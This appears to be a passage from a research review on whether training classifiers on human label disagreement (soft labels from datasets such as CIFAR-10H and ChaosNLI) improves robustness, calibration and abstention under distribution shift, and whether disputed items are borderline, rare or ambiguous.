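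The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) rose by about the same amount on both datasets, 7.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 percent on ImageNet-Far. The benefit therefore grows on one scale, shrinks on another and stays level on a third. None of these scales is the only correct one, so the results only weakly support the prediction. They do show that the benefit persisted under a large shift.

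Cross-entropy fell by 29 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 38 percent on ImageNet-Far, which looks like better support. But if the 29 percent was calculated from the rounded values 0.7 and 0.5, the actual reduction could be anywhere from 15 to 40 percent.

### Better guesses or lower confidence?

There is a bigger problem with the cross-entropy result: as with label smoothing, lower confidence alone could explain it.

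Suppose a network gives its top label a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine labels. Its cross-entropy is 0.01 when it is right and 6.80 when it is wrong. If it gives the top label only 0.80, the values are 0.22 and 3.81. At the accuracy of the hard-label networks, this change would reduce average cross-entropy from 1.13 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10 (28 percent) and from 3.45 to 2.04 on ImageNet-Far (41 percent).

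These reductions are close to the ones in the experiment, and the larger one is again on the distant pictures, where mistakes are more common. Yet the network in this example gives the same answers as before. The example shows that lower confidence could have caused the reductions in the experiment, but it doesn't show that it did, because the real networks' confidence varied from picture to picture.

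Peterson and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaling control, which would help show whether the soft labels did much more than reduce overconfidence. A researcher could fit one temperature for each network on held-out pictures from the original source, then compare the networks' cross-entropy on the distant pictures. If the hard-label networks caught up, reduced overconfidence would explain most of the soft labels' advantage.

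A change of temperature can't explain two of their results, the gain in accuracy and the gain of about 5 percent in what they call second-best accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Second-best accuracy concerns whether a network's second choice is sensible as well as its first. So the networks learned something from the votes about which labels are plausible alternatives. But the team measured second-best accuracy only on held-out CIFAR-10H pictures, not on the shifted ones.

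They also found that the soft-label networks were far less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right. Temperature scaling can have a similar effect, so this isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment. With two labels, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.97 and a probability of 0.90 to 0.75. If a network tends to be somewhat less confident when it is wrong, temperature scaling will lower its confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

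### Do the votes matter, or only the softness?

In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues compared human votes with other ways of softening the labels. They first trained the eight networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with hard labels. They then continued training on 9,000 CIFAR-10H pictures at a time, with five kinds of target:

- **Hard labels:** the official CIFAR-10 label.
- **Mixup:** a method that needs no human votes. It blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion, so that a picture made of 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck.
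- **Class-level soft labels:** the average of the human votes for a whole category. Every cat picture has the same target, whether people found it clear or not.
- **Per-image soft labels:** the human label distribution for each picture.
- **Sampled labels:** a single label drawn at random from the picture's votes, with a new draw on each pass through the data.

The table gives the cross-entropy for each target, averaged over the eight networks. The last column is for version 6 of CIFAR-10.1, which has the same number of pictures in every category.

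| Training target | Held-out human votes | Held-out official labels | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class-level soft labels | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Per-image soft labels | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Sampled labels | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from matching human uncertainty, not just from softer labels. The first column supports this, since training on per-image votes matched people best and class-level labels gave only 65 percent as much improvement over hard labels. Even an ensemble of all eight networks, before any training on the votes, had a cross-entropy of 0.41, worse than any single network trained on per-image votes.

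The support is much weaker on new pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, class-level labels gave 85 percent of the improvement that per-image labels gave, and mixup, which uses no human votes, gave 62 percent. Class-level labels did better than per-image labels on PyramidNet (0.32 against 0.34, where lower is better) and on one of the two ResNet variants. Mixup did better than per-image labels on both ResNet variants. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on knowing which pictures people disagreed about.

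Results scored against the official labels also suggest that lower confidence played a part. On held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, training on per-image soft labels gave a higher cross-entropy than training on hard labels for seven of the eight networks and the same for the eighth. Lower confidence slightly raises cross-entropy on pictures that a network nearly always gets right and reduces it where the network makes more mistakes. Networks that had learned real human uncertainty could show the same pattern, so this doesn't settle the question either.

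The benefit was also smaller for better networks. On CIFAR-10.1, per-image labels lowered the cross-entropy by 0.09 to 0.11 for the four networks that had done worst with hard labels, but by 0.01 to 0.05 for the other four. Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from human labels in this experiment, but they don't report a gain. They tested mixup and class-level labels only on CIFAR-10.1, the mildest shift, so we don't know how either would have done on ImageNet-Far.

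Sampled labels did at least as well as per-image soft labels on CIFAR-10.1, although the two methods have the same average loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, worked out how they differ. Training moves the network's scores in proportion to the gap between its probabilities q and the target. With a soft label the target is the vote distribution p. With a sampled label it is e, which has a 1 for the drawn label and 0 for the others. The average squared gap is then

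E‖q − e‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σ pₖ²

The extra amount, 1 − Σ pₖ², is zero for a unanimous picture, 0.32 for an 80-to-20 vote and 0.50 for an even split between two labels. Sampling therefore adds noise to training, mostly on disputed pictures. In their experiments, networks trained with sampled labels ended up in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Some earlier research links such regions to better performance on new data. Flatness might therefore explain the small advantage on CIFAR-10.1, but nobody has shown that it does.

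Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also partly replicated the accuracy result. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten random seeds. Accuracy was 86.9 percent with soft labels and 85.7 percent with majority votes, a difference close to the 1-point gain in the 2019 study. Corrected labels can't explain this gain, because the soft labels and the majority labels came from the same votes. Mixup was more accurate than either, at 88.2 percent, but its uncertainty followed human disagreement less closely (rank correlation of 0.25, versus 0.39 for soft labels).

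They tested how well their networks could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers and from objects in other categories, but not how accurate the networks were on shifted pictures. On most measures, networks trained on sampled labels were slightly better at telling the pictures apart than networks trained on soft labels. None of the networks in those comparisons was trained on majority votes, so the results don't show whether human votes help.

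### Adversarial attacks

Peterson and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures altered to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, L is the loss and ε is the size of the change. The team set ε to 4, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. A change that small is hard for people to notice.

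After the attack, average accuracy was 21 percent for the networks trained further on hard labels and 25 percent for those trained on human votes. Training on human votes improved accuracy for five of the eight networks, made no difference for one and reduced it slightly for two. The largest gains were 12 percentage points for one ResNet variant and 11 for Wide ResNet. Training on human votes also halved average cross-entropy, from 5.7 to 2.8.

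Although training on votes halved the cross-entropy, most of the networks trained this way still did worse than 2.3, the score of a network that gives all ten labels the same probability. Their lower loss may again mean only that they made their mistakes less confidently.

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this kind of step many times while keeping the total change small. It reduced accuracy to 0 percent for networks trained on hard labels and 1 percent for those trained on human votes, so training on votes does not protect against a determined attacker. The loss did rise more slowly for the networks trained on votes, which Peterson and colleagues took to mean that these networks are much harder to attack.

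### Language models on new kinds of text

*Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) includes a form of the temperature control that the image study lacks. Wright and Augenstein trained RoBERTa, a language model, on four tasks. For each task, either the text or the source of the labels changed between training and testing.

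| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 800 sentence pairs, 10 votes each | SNLI |
| Finding causes in medical text | 975 sentences from research abstracts, at least 15 votes each | 1,126 sentences from health news and research papers |
| Parts of speech | 1,000 tweets, at least 5 votes per word | 3,914 sentences from the Wall Street Journal |
| Toxic comments | Online comments labelled by people from selected identity groups | Other comments from the same collection, labelled by the original crowd |

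To compare the models' uncertainty fairly, Wright and Augenstein split each test set in half, fitted each model's temperature on one half and measured its loss on the other. They repeated this with five different splits. Fitting the temperature meant that no model gained an advantage from being less confident overall. Soft labels could still improve the loss on every task except part-of-speech tagging, so on those three tasks at least, they improved something other than the overall level of confidence.

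The choice of soft label mattered a great deal, though. Wright and Augenstein turned the votes into probabilities in four ways: plain vote shares, a softmax over the vote counts, and two statistical models of how reliable each annotator was, Dawid–Skene and MACE. No method was best on every task. The softmax labels worked well for entailment and medical text but badly for toxic comments, while the statistical models worked well for toxic comments but badly for the other two.

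Wright and Augenstein therefore combined all four. Their most consistent combination was the distribution with the smallest total Jensen–Shannon divergence from the four originals. It was best or nearly best on every task, but it didn't always beat the best single method.

Several of these labels don't preserve much of the human disagreement. If ten people split 7 to 3, the softmax of the counts is 0.98 and 0.02, which is almost a hard label. The Dawid–Skene model estimates one true label for each item, treating annotators' inconsistencies as errors. Good results with these methods therefore support handling crowd votes carefully more than they support teaching a model how much people disagree.

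Results for the models' answers were also mixed. On entailment and medical text, training on soft labels led to better scores than training on expert labels, and adding the expert labels made the scores worse. But both training sets had fewer than 1,000 items, and the results varied widely across the 20 random seeds.

For part-of-speech tagging, training on expert labels alone worked best. Wright and Augenstein suggest this is because the experts corrected the output of a program trained on Wall Street Journal text, the same kind of text as the test set. The crowd labeled from scratch and saw only three words at a time.

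On toxic comments, models trained on the new annotators' majority votes scored almost 20 points lower, out of 100, than models trained on the original crowd's labels. Soft labels from the new annotators recovered much of this loss when Wright and Augenstein used one of the statistical models or a combination. The training and test comments came from the same collection, so this result concerns a change in annotators, not unfamiliar text.

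### Using predicted disagreement to decide when to abstain

A model can also use human disagreement without learning its answers from soft labels. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) tried this in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* for hate speech detection and natural language inference, with a system that can decline to answer.

Khurana and colleagues first tried ordinary soft-label training with RoBERTa-large, using about 42,000 posts with one to five votes each. They let the model answer only when its confidence was high enough. To reach 95 percent accuracy, the soft-label model could answer only 32 percent of the test posts, while the model trained on majority votes could answer 48 percent. They think one to five votes per post were too few to learn how the wider crowd would vote. They didn't try the soft-label model on posts from other datasets.

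Their own method leaves the majority-vote model unchanged and adds a second, small network that predicts how people would vote. The system abstains if the main model's distribution is too far from the predicted distribution of votes. Some versions also use the main model's entropy, so that the system abstains when the two distributions are similar but both uncertain.

For natural language inference, the small network learned from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item. No hate speech dataset had nearly that many votes per item, so Khurana and colleagues took 24 people who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts, trained a separate small network to predict each person's labels, and combined the predictions.

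They tested the system on five datasets that the main model had not seen in training. The scores below are roughly the model's average accuracy as the share of items it answers rises from almost none to all. Both columns use the same main model. In the "Confidence" column, the model abstains when its own confidence is low. The "Predicted votes" column uses the version of the method that measures distance by adding up the differences in probability and also counts entropy.

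| Test set | Confidence | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Founta (hate speech) | 0.770 | 0.789 |
| HateCheck (hate speech) | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| ANLI (inference) | 0.281 | 0.301 |
| WANLI (inference) | 0.726 | 0.731 |

Predicted votes helped on all five datasets, by a lot on HateCheck and by very little on WANLI. On ANLI, both scores are below the score of about 0.33 expected from random guessing among three labels. People wrote the ANLI items to fool language models, and the main model's confidence predicted its mistakes there worse than chance.

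The hate speech gains may be somewhat too high, because Khurana and colleagues chose which group of annotators to imitate based on what worked best on each test set. On Founta, a related version of the method that imitated the other group scored only 0.776, not significantly better than confidence alone. The small networks had also learned from hate speech collections that the main model had never seen. A second model trained on majority votes from those same collections might have helped as much. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from predicting disagreement rather than from the additional data.

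### Few recent replications

Few researchers seem to have repeated the main 2019 test, which trained the same network on hard and soft labels and then tested it on data increasingly different from the training data. Most work from 2025 and 2026 tests models on new items from the same source as the training data.

In that work, models trained on soft labels often match human votes more closely without giving better answers. Singh and colleagues, for example, measured an accuracy of 78.1 percent with soft labels and 78.5 percent with hard labels on their CIFAR-10H pictures. They also report "improved robustness", meaning that soft-label models could train for longer before overfitting, not that they coped better with a shift in the data. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) also found that a text classifier matched the distribution of annotators' answers more closely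 with soft labels, but gave slightly better answers with hard labels.

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) reports that BERT and RoBERTa did better on ANLI after training on human label distributions than after training on majority labels, and presents this as evidence of greater robustness. This is weak evidence that the models can handle new data, because with ChaosNLI's distributions they scored only 0.27 to 0.36, and random guessing would get about 0.33.

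The effect of training large pretrained models on human votes is largely untested under distribution shift. It could be small, since better networks gained less in the 2019 experiment. Repeating that experiment with a current image model would also require a different test set, because the broad collections of web images used for pretraining probably include many pictures of zebras.

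## Are disputed items borderline cases, rare cases or both?

Many disputed items are borderline cases, and some of those are also rare. How often borderline cases are rare depends on how well the categories separate, and nobody seems to have measured this directly for the votes in CIFAR-10H. The overlap matters for the conjecture because training constrains a model least where examples are scarce. If disputed items are common, a model can learn from thousands of them.

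### A model with two classes

Suppose items differ in a single feature, x, and belong to one of two equally common classes. In each class x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and the class averages are at −μ and μ. The density of items at x, meaning how common items with that value are, is

p(x) = ½ φ(x + μ) + ½ φ(x − μ)

where φ is the standard bell curve. The share of those items that belong to the right-hand class is

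P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μx))

Suppose also that people's votes split in exactly these proportions. Then the most disputed items are at the midpoint, x = 0, where the vote is even.

When the class averages are −1 and 1, the density at the midpoint is 0.24, slightly higher than at either average, so the most disputed items are also the most common. Items at x = 4 are about a hundred times rarer, but almost nobody would disagree about them because only one in 3,000 belongs to the left-hand class. When the averages are −3 and 3, the most disputed items are rare, because items at the midpoint are 45 times rarer than items at either average.

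The table counts an item as disputed if the less popular label gets at least 20 percent of the votes.

| | Averages at −1 and 1 | Averages at −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the midpoint | 0.242 | 0.004 |
| Density at each class average | 0.226 | 0.199 |
| Share of all items that are disputed | 33% | 0.2% |
| Share of disputed items that are among the rarest tenth | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the rarest tenth that is disputed | 0% | 2% |

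Even in the right-hand column, where every disputed item is rare, hardly any rare items are disputed. Half of the rare items are on the side of their class farthest from the other class, and most of the rest are still too far from the midpoint for people to disagree about their labels. Looking for rare items would be a poor way to find disputed ones in either case.

CIFAR-10H looks more like the well-separated case, since fewer than a tenth of its pictures exceed an entropy threshold of 0.25. But real pictures vary in many ways. If a picture shows an ordinary animal against an unusual background, whether it counts as rare depends on which features matter.

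### Where the votes go

If disputed pictures lie between categories, their votes should fall mostly on two related labels, such as cat and dog, rather than scatter over all ten. Mistakes in CIFAR-N, the crowd labels for CIFAR-10's training pictures, fit this pattern. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied pictures whose wrong crowd label a network would also have chosen without training on that picture. They mapped the pictures by similarity using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and found that the wrong label usually came from the nearest neighbouring category. For example, people labelled deer as horses, and airplanes as ships or birds.

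Many of these pictures formed tight groups inside their category rather than at its edge, especially among the deer and the cats. Some of the "deer" look like moose, and Lim and colleagues suggest that they may be out of distribution. A picture of a moose could be both borderline and atypical, because a moose is an unusual sort of deer and also looks a little like a horse. This evidence is limited because it concerns single wrong labels, not the spread of many votes, and because a two-dimensional map can distort the distances between groups.

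When people grade something on a scale, most of their disagreement is also between neighbouring grades. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), 22 people graded webcam images of Mount Fuji as Perfect, Clear, Cloudy or Obscured. Their votes matched one author's reference labels 49.1 percent of the time, but 95.4 percent were within one grade. Merging the four grades into Good and Poor raised agreement to 90.2 percent.

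The worst confusion was between Cloudy (cloud covers much of the mountain) and Obscured (cloud hides most or all of it). When the reference label was Cloudy, 59 percent of the votes were for Obscured and only 21 percent for Cloudy. Such a lopsided split suggests that most people drew the line in a different place from the author rather than guessing. The author was inconsistent too, and changed 54 percent of the labels when relabelling 232 images after three months. Among the 161 images that got one of the four grades both times, 94 percent received grades that were at most one grade apart. Rarity probably doesn't explain these disagreements, because mountains are often partly behind cloud.

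Other disputed pictures may not closely resemble any category. According to Singh and Pakrashi, people disagree about both boundary cases and low-quality pictures in CIFAR-10H. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores CIFAR-10H pictures by comparing people's votes with the official label. Some of its highest-scoring pictures are hard to recognise, but others have the wrong official label, and people may agree about what those show.

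An experiment in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) gives a hint of how common the unrecognisable kind is. The researchers added 45 detectors to a CIFAR-10 network, one for each pair of categories. The cat–dog detector, for instance, learned to respond to features that cats and dogs share and other categories lack. A clear picture of a cat should trigger the nine detectors for pairs that include cats, and no others. About 9 percent of test pictures failed this check.

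Nanda and colleagues then had 30 people label each picture. For pictures that passed the check, people chose the correct category 91 percent of the time, and the average entropy of their votes was 0.22. For those that failed, the figures were 83 percent and 0.39. Among the pictures that failed, 75 percent of those on which no label won more than half of the votes drew a response from fewer than six detectors, compared with 48 percent of the others.

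A picture with clear features of both a cat and a dog should trigger up to 17 detectors, since 17 pairs include at least one of the two. The low counts suggest that many of the most disputed pictures did not clearly resemble any class. But a detector responded only if its estimated probability was above one half, so a picture that looked half like a cat might also have triggered very few.

### Sentences with two readings

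A sentence can be disputed because it is ambiguous, even if it is neither borderline nor unusual. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built a natural language inference dataset called AmbiEnt to study such ambiguity. Each of its 1,645 sentence pairs comes with every label that fits some reasonable reading. About 35 percent of the pairs have more than one label, and for these the dataset also includes a rewritten version for each reading.

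Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair. They first chose one label for the pair, then said which of three paraphrases were possible readings of the ambiguous sentence, and finally labelled the pair again with each paraphrase in place of that sentence. One paraphrase was usually a decoy that the team made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.

| Premise and hypothesis | Votes on the original | Votes on the rewritten versions |
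|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." The cat was not hit by a car. | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | "I'm worried": 9 neutral. "I'm sorry to share that": 9 contradiction |
| John and Anna are married. They are not a couple. | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | "Both married": 7 neutral, 2 entailment. "Married to each other": 9 contradiction |
| It is March, and a wedding is planned for next December. It is planned for next year. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment. "The coming December": 9 contradiction |

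Agreement on the original pairs was only 0.12 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 on the rewritten pairs. The crowdworkers accepted 96.7 percent of the true readings and 46.7 percent of the decoys, so they weren't just accepting everything. On average, 93.7 percent of them accepted all the true readings of a sentence, including any that their own first label had ruled out.

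Liu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity explains much of the variation in inference labels. Their experiment supports this for sentences that linguists had already identified as ambiguous. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity, and Jiang and de Marneffe found many other causes, such as gaps in the guidelines, when they sorted ChaosNLI items. The third step may also have made agreement look a little easier to reach than it is, because the crowdworkers had just seen the readings side by side.

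These items fit the two-class model badly. "John and Anna are married" has two distinct meanings rather than one that falls halfway between them, and the label is fairly clear under each. The sentence is also very ordinary, so a language model's training data probably included many like it.

A language model generated most of the sentence pairs, and the team kept only those for which a trained classifier gave at least two labels a probability of 5 percent or more. Linguists still found only one reading for most of the pairs, so slight uncertainty in the classifier was a weak sign of ambiguity.

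### People's boundaries and a network's boundaries

"Borderline" can also refer to a network's own decision boundary, where its two highest label scores are equal. This boundary depends on the network and its training, so it need not match the line people draw between two categories. Pavlovic and colleagues found, using synthetic digits, that images that are ambiguous to a network often aren't ambiguous to people in the same way.

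Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, measured how close CIFAR-10's test pictures are to a network's decision boundaries. The network's last hidden layer turns each picture into 64 numbers, and the label scores are weighted sums of those numbers, so the exact distance from a picture to the nearest boundary can be calculated.

Yousefzadeh also measured how far each test picture is from the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training pictures, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. All the test pictures were outside the hull, but 78.3 percent were closer to it than to a decision boundary, and the rest were closer to a boundary. Yousefzadeh proposes using the difference between the two distances as an indicator of ambiguity, so that a picture counts as ambiguous if it is near a boundary and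 far from the training data.

One example is a picture of a bird with parallel wires above and below it. In the 64-number space, the picture was 0.37 from the nearest boundary and 2.14 from the hull. After Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, it was 1.23 from the boundary and 0.61 from the hull. The training set has 5,000 pictures of birds, but none with wires like these.

Most people have seen birds near wires and would presumably call this one a bird without hesitation. The wires made the picture atypical for the network, which was enough to bring it close to the boundary. A network can therefore be uncertain about a picture that doesn't fall between two human categories. This may be one reason why predictive entropy is a poor guide to which pictures people dispute.

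According to Yousefzadeh, most of the pictures that the indicator flags as ambiguous were also ambiguous to people in earlier experiments, including those by Peterson and colleagues. However, the paper gives no correlation, and the indicator combines two distances that would have to be separated to show whether the disputed pictures were borderline, atypical or both. The distances also depend on the space in which they are measured. In pixel space, nearly every picture is close to a decision boundary and far from the hull.

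### How researchers measure rarity

Counting similar pictures is hard because nobody has a definitive measure of similarity. Researchers often test instead whether networks can label a picture correctly without having trained on it. If they usually can, the other pictures must contain enough information to label it.

The consistency score, or C-score, from *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020) puts this idea into numbers. For a picture x with label y,

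C(x, y) = average over n of Pr[f(x) = y]

where f is a network trained on n randomly chosen examples that do not include x. Suppose that networks get a close-up of an ostrich right 10 percent of the time after training on a small set, 40 percent on a medium one and 85 percent on a large one. Its score is the average, 0.45. Ordinary birds would score close to 1, and a cat with the label "truck" close to 0. The scores for CIFAR-10 hardly depend on the network design, with rank correlations above 0.91 between one design and three others.

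A disputed picture can have a high consistency score. In the two-class model with averages at −1 and 1, people would split 60 to 40 over an item at x = 0.2. Suppose a simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the average training examples of the two classes. With only 50 examples per class, the boundary would fall to the left of this item in about 98 percent of training sets, and the classifier would give the item its more popular label. The item's score will then be near 1 if that is also the official label, even though 40 percent of people disagree with that label, and near 0 if the official label is the less popular one. The score is around one half only when people split almost evenly.

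A picture's C-score depends on the training set as well as the picture itself. *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency* (2022) reports an attempt to predict C-scores from image features alone. The predictions for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, were off by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better method might have reduced the error, but an error like this would be expected if the score depends largely on the other pictures in the training set.

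The memorisation score is a related measure. It compares networks that trained on an example with networks that did not:

mem(x, y) = Pr[f(x) = y, trained with x] − Pr[f(x) = y, trained without x]

A high memorization score means that networks get an example's label right only if they have trained on that example, which can happen because the example is atypical or its label is wrong. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers instead leave out 30 percent of the examples at a time and average over many training runs.

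Lim and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-N's wrong labels, with 1,500 networks. They point out that a low score can mean either that the networks predict the label even without training on the example, or that they fail to learn it even with training. When the team replaced people's mistakes with random ones that had the same overall pattern of confusion between categories, networks often failed to learn the wrong labels at all. Networks were more likely to predict people's real mistakes without having trained on those pictures.

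Such predictions are possible because people make the same mistake on similar pictures. If annotators often call moose-like deer "horse", a network can learn this pattern from some of those pictures and apply it to the rest. A picture that people mislabel can therefore score as typical on such a measure.

### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

A network's confidence in the given label doesn't reveal why an example is hard. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, using training sets in which they knew the cause of the difficulty. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60 percent typical examples, 20 percent atypical ones and 20 percent noisy ones, whose labels they had shuffled. In one version, the atypical examples were the 20 percent of pictures with the lowest C-scores. In another, they were ordinary pictures that appeared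 once, while the typical ones appeared twice.

During training, the team ranked the examples by the probability that the network gave to each one's label. Without further intervention, the atypical examples overlapped heavily with the noisy ones, and the overlap grew as training went on. By the end, the team could not tell the two groups apart from these probabilities.

The team then tried data augmentation, which makes new versions of a picture by flipping and cropping it. They expected extra versions of an atypical picture to help the network learn it, because its label is correct. Extra versions of a frog labeled "truck" should help much less, because all the other frogs in the training set are labeled "frog".

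Augmenting every picture separated the two groups, but the gap began to narrow late in training as the network memorised the noisy examples. Targeted augmentation kept the groups separate until the end of training. For this, the team waited until after three passes through the data, then augmented only the 20% of examples with the lowest probabilities, reselecting them on each pass.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, low C-scores | CIFAR-10, single copies | CIFAR-100, low C-scores | CIFAR-100, single copies |
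|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 72.1% | 60.7% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| All pictures | 77.0% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| Targeted | 85.4% | 83.1% | 56.4% | 48.8% |

Targeted augmentation also gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, augmenting every picture gave accuracy four to six points higher, so the method that best separates the groups doesn't always produce the most accurate model.

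D'souza and colleagues describe the atypical examples as a source of epistemic uncertainty and the noisy ones as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. But the noisy examples have shuffled labels, which differ from human disagreement in two ways. Most pictures with a shuffled label are clear, so new annotators would agree on what they show. Shuffling is also as likely to label a cat "truck" as "dog", whereas people mostly confuse related categories and often make the same mistake on similar pictures.

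The method might therefore give a different result for pictures that people really dispute. Suppose the training set has many blurs that could be cats or dogs, half with each label. The network would learn little from extra versions of one blur labelled "cat", because similar blurs are labelled "dog" just as often. Its probability for "cat" should settle around one half, above most of the shuffled examples and below the atypical ones that the network had learned. Nobody seems to have run this test on a dataset with many votes per picture.

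### The missing comparison

The obvious test of whether disputed pictures are atypical is to compare the entropy of each picture's votes with a measure of its rarity. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for CIFAR-10H or ImageNet-ReaL using either consistency or memorisation scores.

The closest result on density comes from Mucsányi and colleagues. The Mahalanobis method in their benchmark fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network features of each category's training pictures and measures how far a new picture's features are from these distributions. On ImageNet-ReaL, this distance was uncorrelated with label entropy, unlike the uncertainty estimates from almost all the other methods.

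This is limited evidence that disputed pictures are no further from the training data than others. The team had tuned the method to detect artificially corrupted pictures, and it was also poor at predicting which ordinary pictures the network would get wrong. Another method in the benchmark, DDU, also uses the density of the training features, and Mucsányi and colleagues do not single it out as an exception. They also note that disputed pictures come from thinly sampled parts of ImageNet, which suggests at least some relation between disagreement and distance from the training data. Label entropy on ImageNet-ReaL is also partly due to pictures that show several objects, rather than to disagreement.

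Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, compared several measures of difficulty with human mistakes. They showed people ImageNet pictures of animals for 17 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. They then tried to predict which answers would be right from three properties of a network:

- how early in training it first got the picture right, which is a cheap substitute for the C-score
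- how early in its sequence of layers its final answer was already recognisable
- how small a change to the picture would alter its answer, which is a distance to the decision boundary

The raw score for the correct category, taken from a network trained to resist deliberately altered pictures, predicted people's answers better than the other three measures combined. Adding those measures to the score did not improve the predictions. Human mistakes thus seem to depend more on how strongly a picture resembles its category, at least as measured by this kind of network, than on how easily a network learns the picture.

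Mistakes after a 17-millisecond glimpse differ from disagreement between people who can look for as long as they like. But Talbot and colleagues also report that, for images of colon tissue labelled by seven experts, the network's score for the correct category was higher, on average, when more of the experts agreed.

The missing comparison would not be hard to make for CIFAR-10H. Its pictures are CIFAR-10's test set, so networks are not normally trained on them. A researcher could train many networks on random subsets of the training set, of different sizes, and record what share of them give each test picture its most popular human label. This share should rise steadily with the size of the training set for an atypical picture, but level off early for a picture that is borderline but common, close to one half if people are evenly split and close to 1 if one label has a clear lead. Comparing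 these curves with the entropy of the votes would show how many disputed pictures are of each kind.

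## Do people disagree more about inputs unlike the training data?

People don't generally disagree more about inputs unlike the training data. They can easily label some pictures that differ from the training data, and they disagree about some that resemble it. But people may disagree when none of the available labels fits, and disputed pictures in ImageNet tend to come from parts of the data with fewer examples. Researchers have tried to separate a model's uncertainty about disputed inputs from its uncertainty about unfamiliar ones, but so far the usual methods separate them only slightly.

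### New to the model, obvious to people

People don't necessarily disagree more about inputs unlike the training data. They agree on the label for a clear photograph of a zebra, even if the classifier was trained only on ordinary horses. They can also disagree about a blurred photograph of a cat when the training data included similar images.

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues compare an unfamiliar but clearly visible object with one that is hidden from view. A person may be able to name the unfamiliar object, so the system should ask one. A person can't identify the hidden object either, so someone needs to take a new picture.

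Photographs of faces provide real examples of the first case. In *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the emotion labels in FER+ and looked at the faces with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty. These included dark-skinned people, a brightly lit face and a face turned away from the camera, even where almost all the annotators agreed. Everyone had labelled the turned face "neutral". The team attributes the uncertainty to the network's earlier training on photographs of mostly white celebrities, whose faces a program had turned to the front. Because these are only a few selected pictures, they don't show how common such cases are.

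In *Defuse* (2021), annotators also mostly agreed on how to label generated pictures of digits, even the kinds of picture that the classifier misclassified. Agreement on those kinds was only slightly lower than on the other generated pictures. Pavlovic and colleagues found about three times as much human uncertainty for synthetic digits as for handwritten ones, but their synthetic digits were blends of two numerals, so ambiguity is a more likely cause than novelty.

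### When none of the labels fits

A zebra fits naturally under the CIFAR-10 label "horse", but some inputs fit none of the available labels. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, consider annotators who have to label a picture of a radio as either a cat or a dog. The annotators know what the picture shows, but the question makes no sense, so Wang and Aitchison expect them to choose at random and split the vote.

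They turn this into a simple model of how people build datasets. S annotators label each picture, and the builders keep it only if everyone agrees. If each annotator has probability pₖ of choosing label k, the chance that they fail to agree is

P(no consensus) = 1 − Σ (pₖ)^S

For the radio, with two labels and three annotators, the formula gives 1 − (0.125 + 0.125), or 0.75. For a clear picture of a cat, it gives zero. An unfamiliar kind of picture with an obvious label would also score zero, so the formula does not measure novelty in general. It applies only to inputs that have no valid label.

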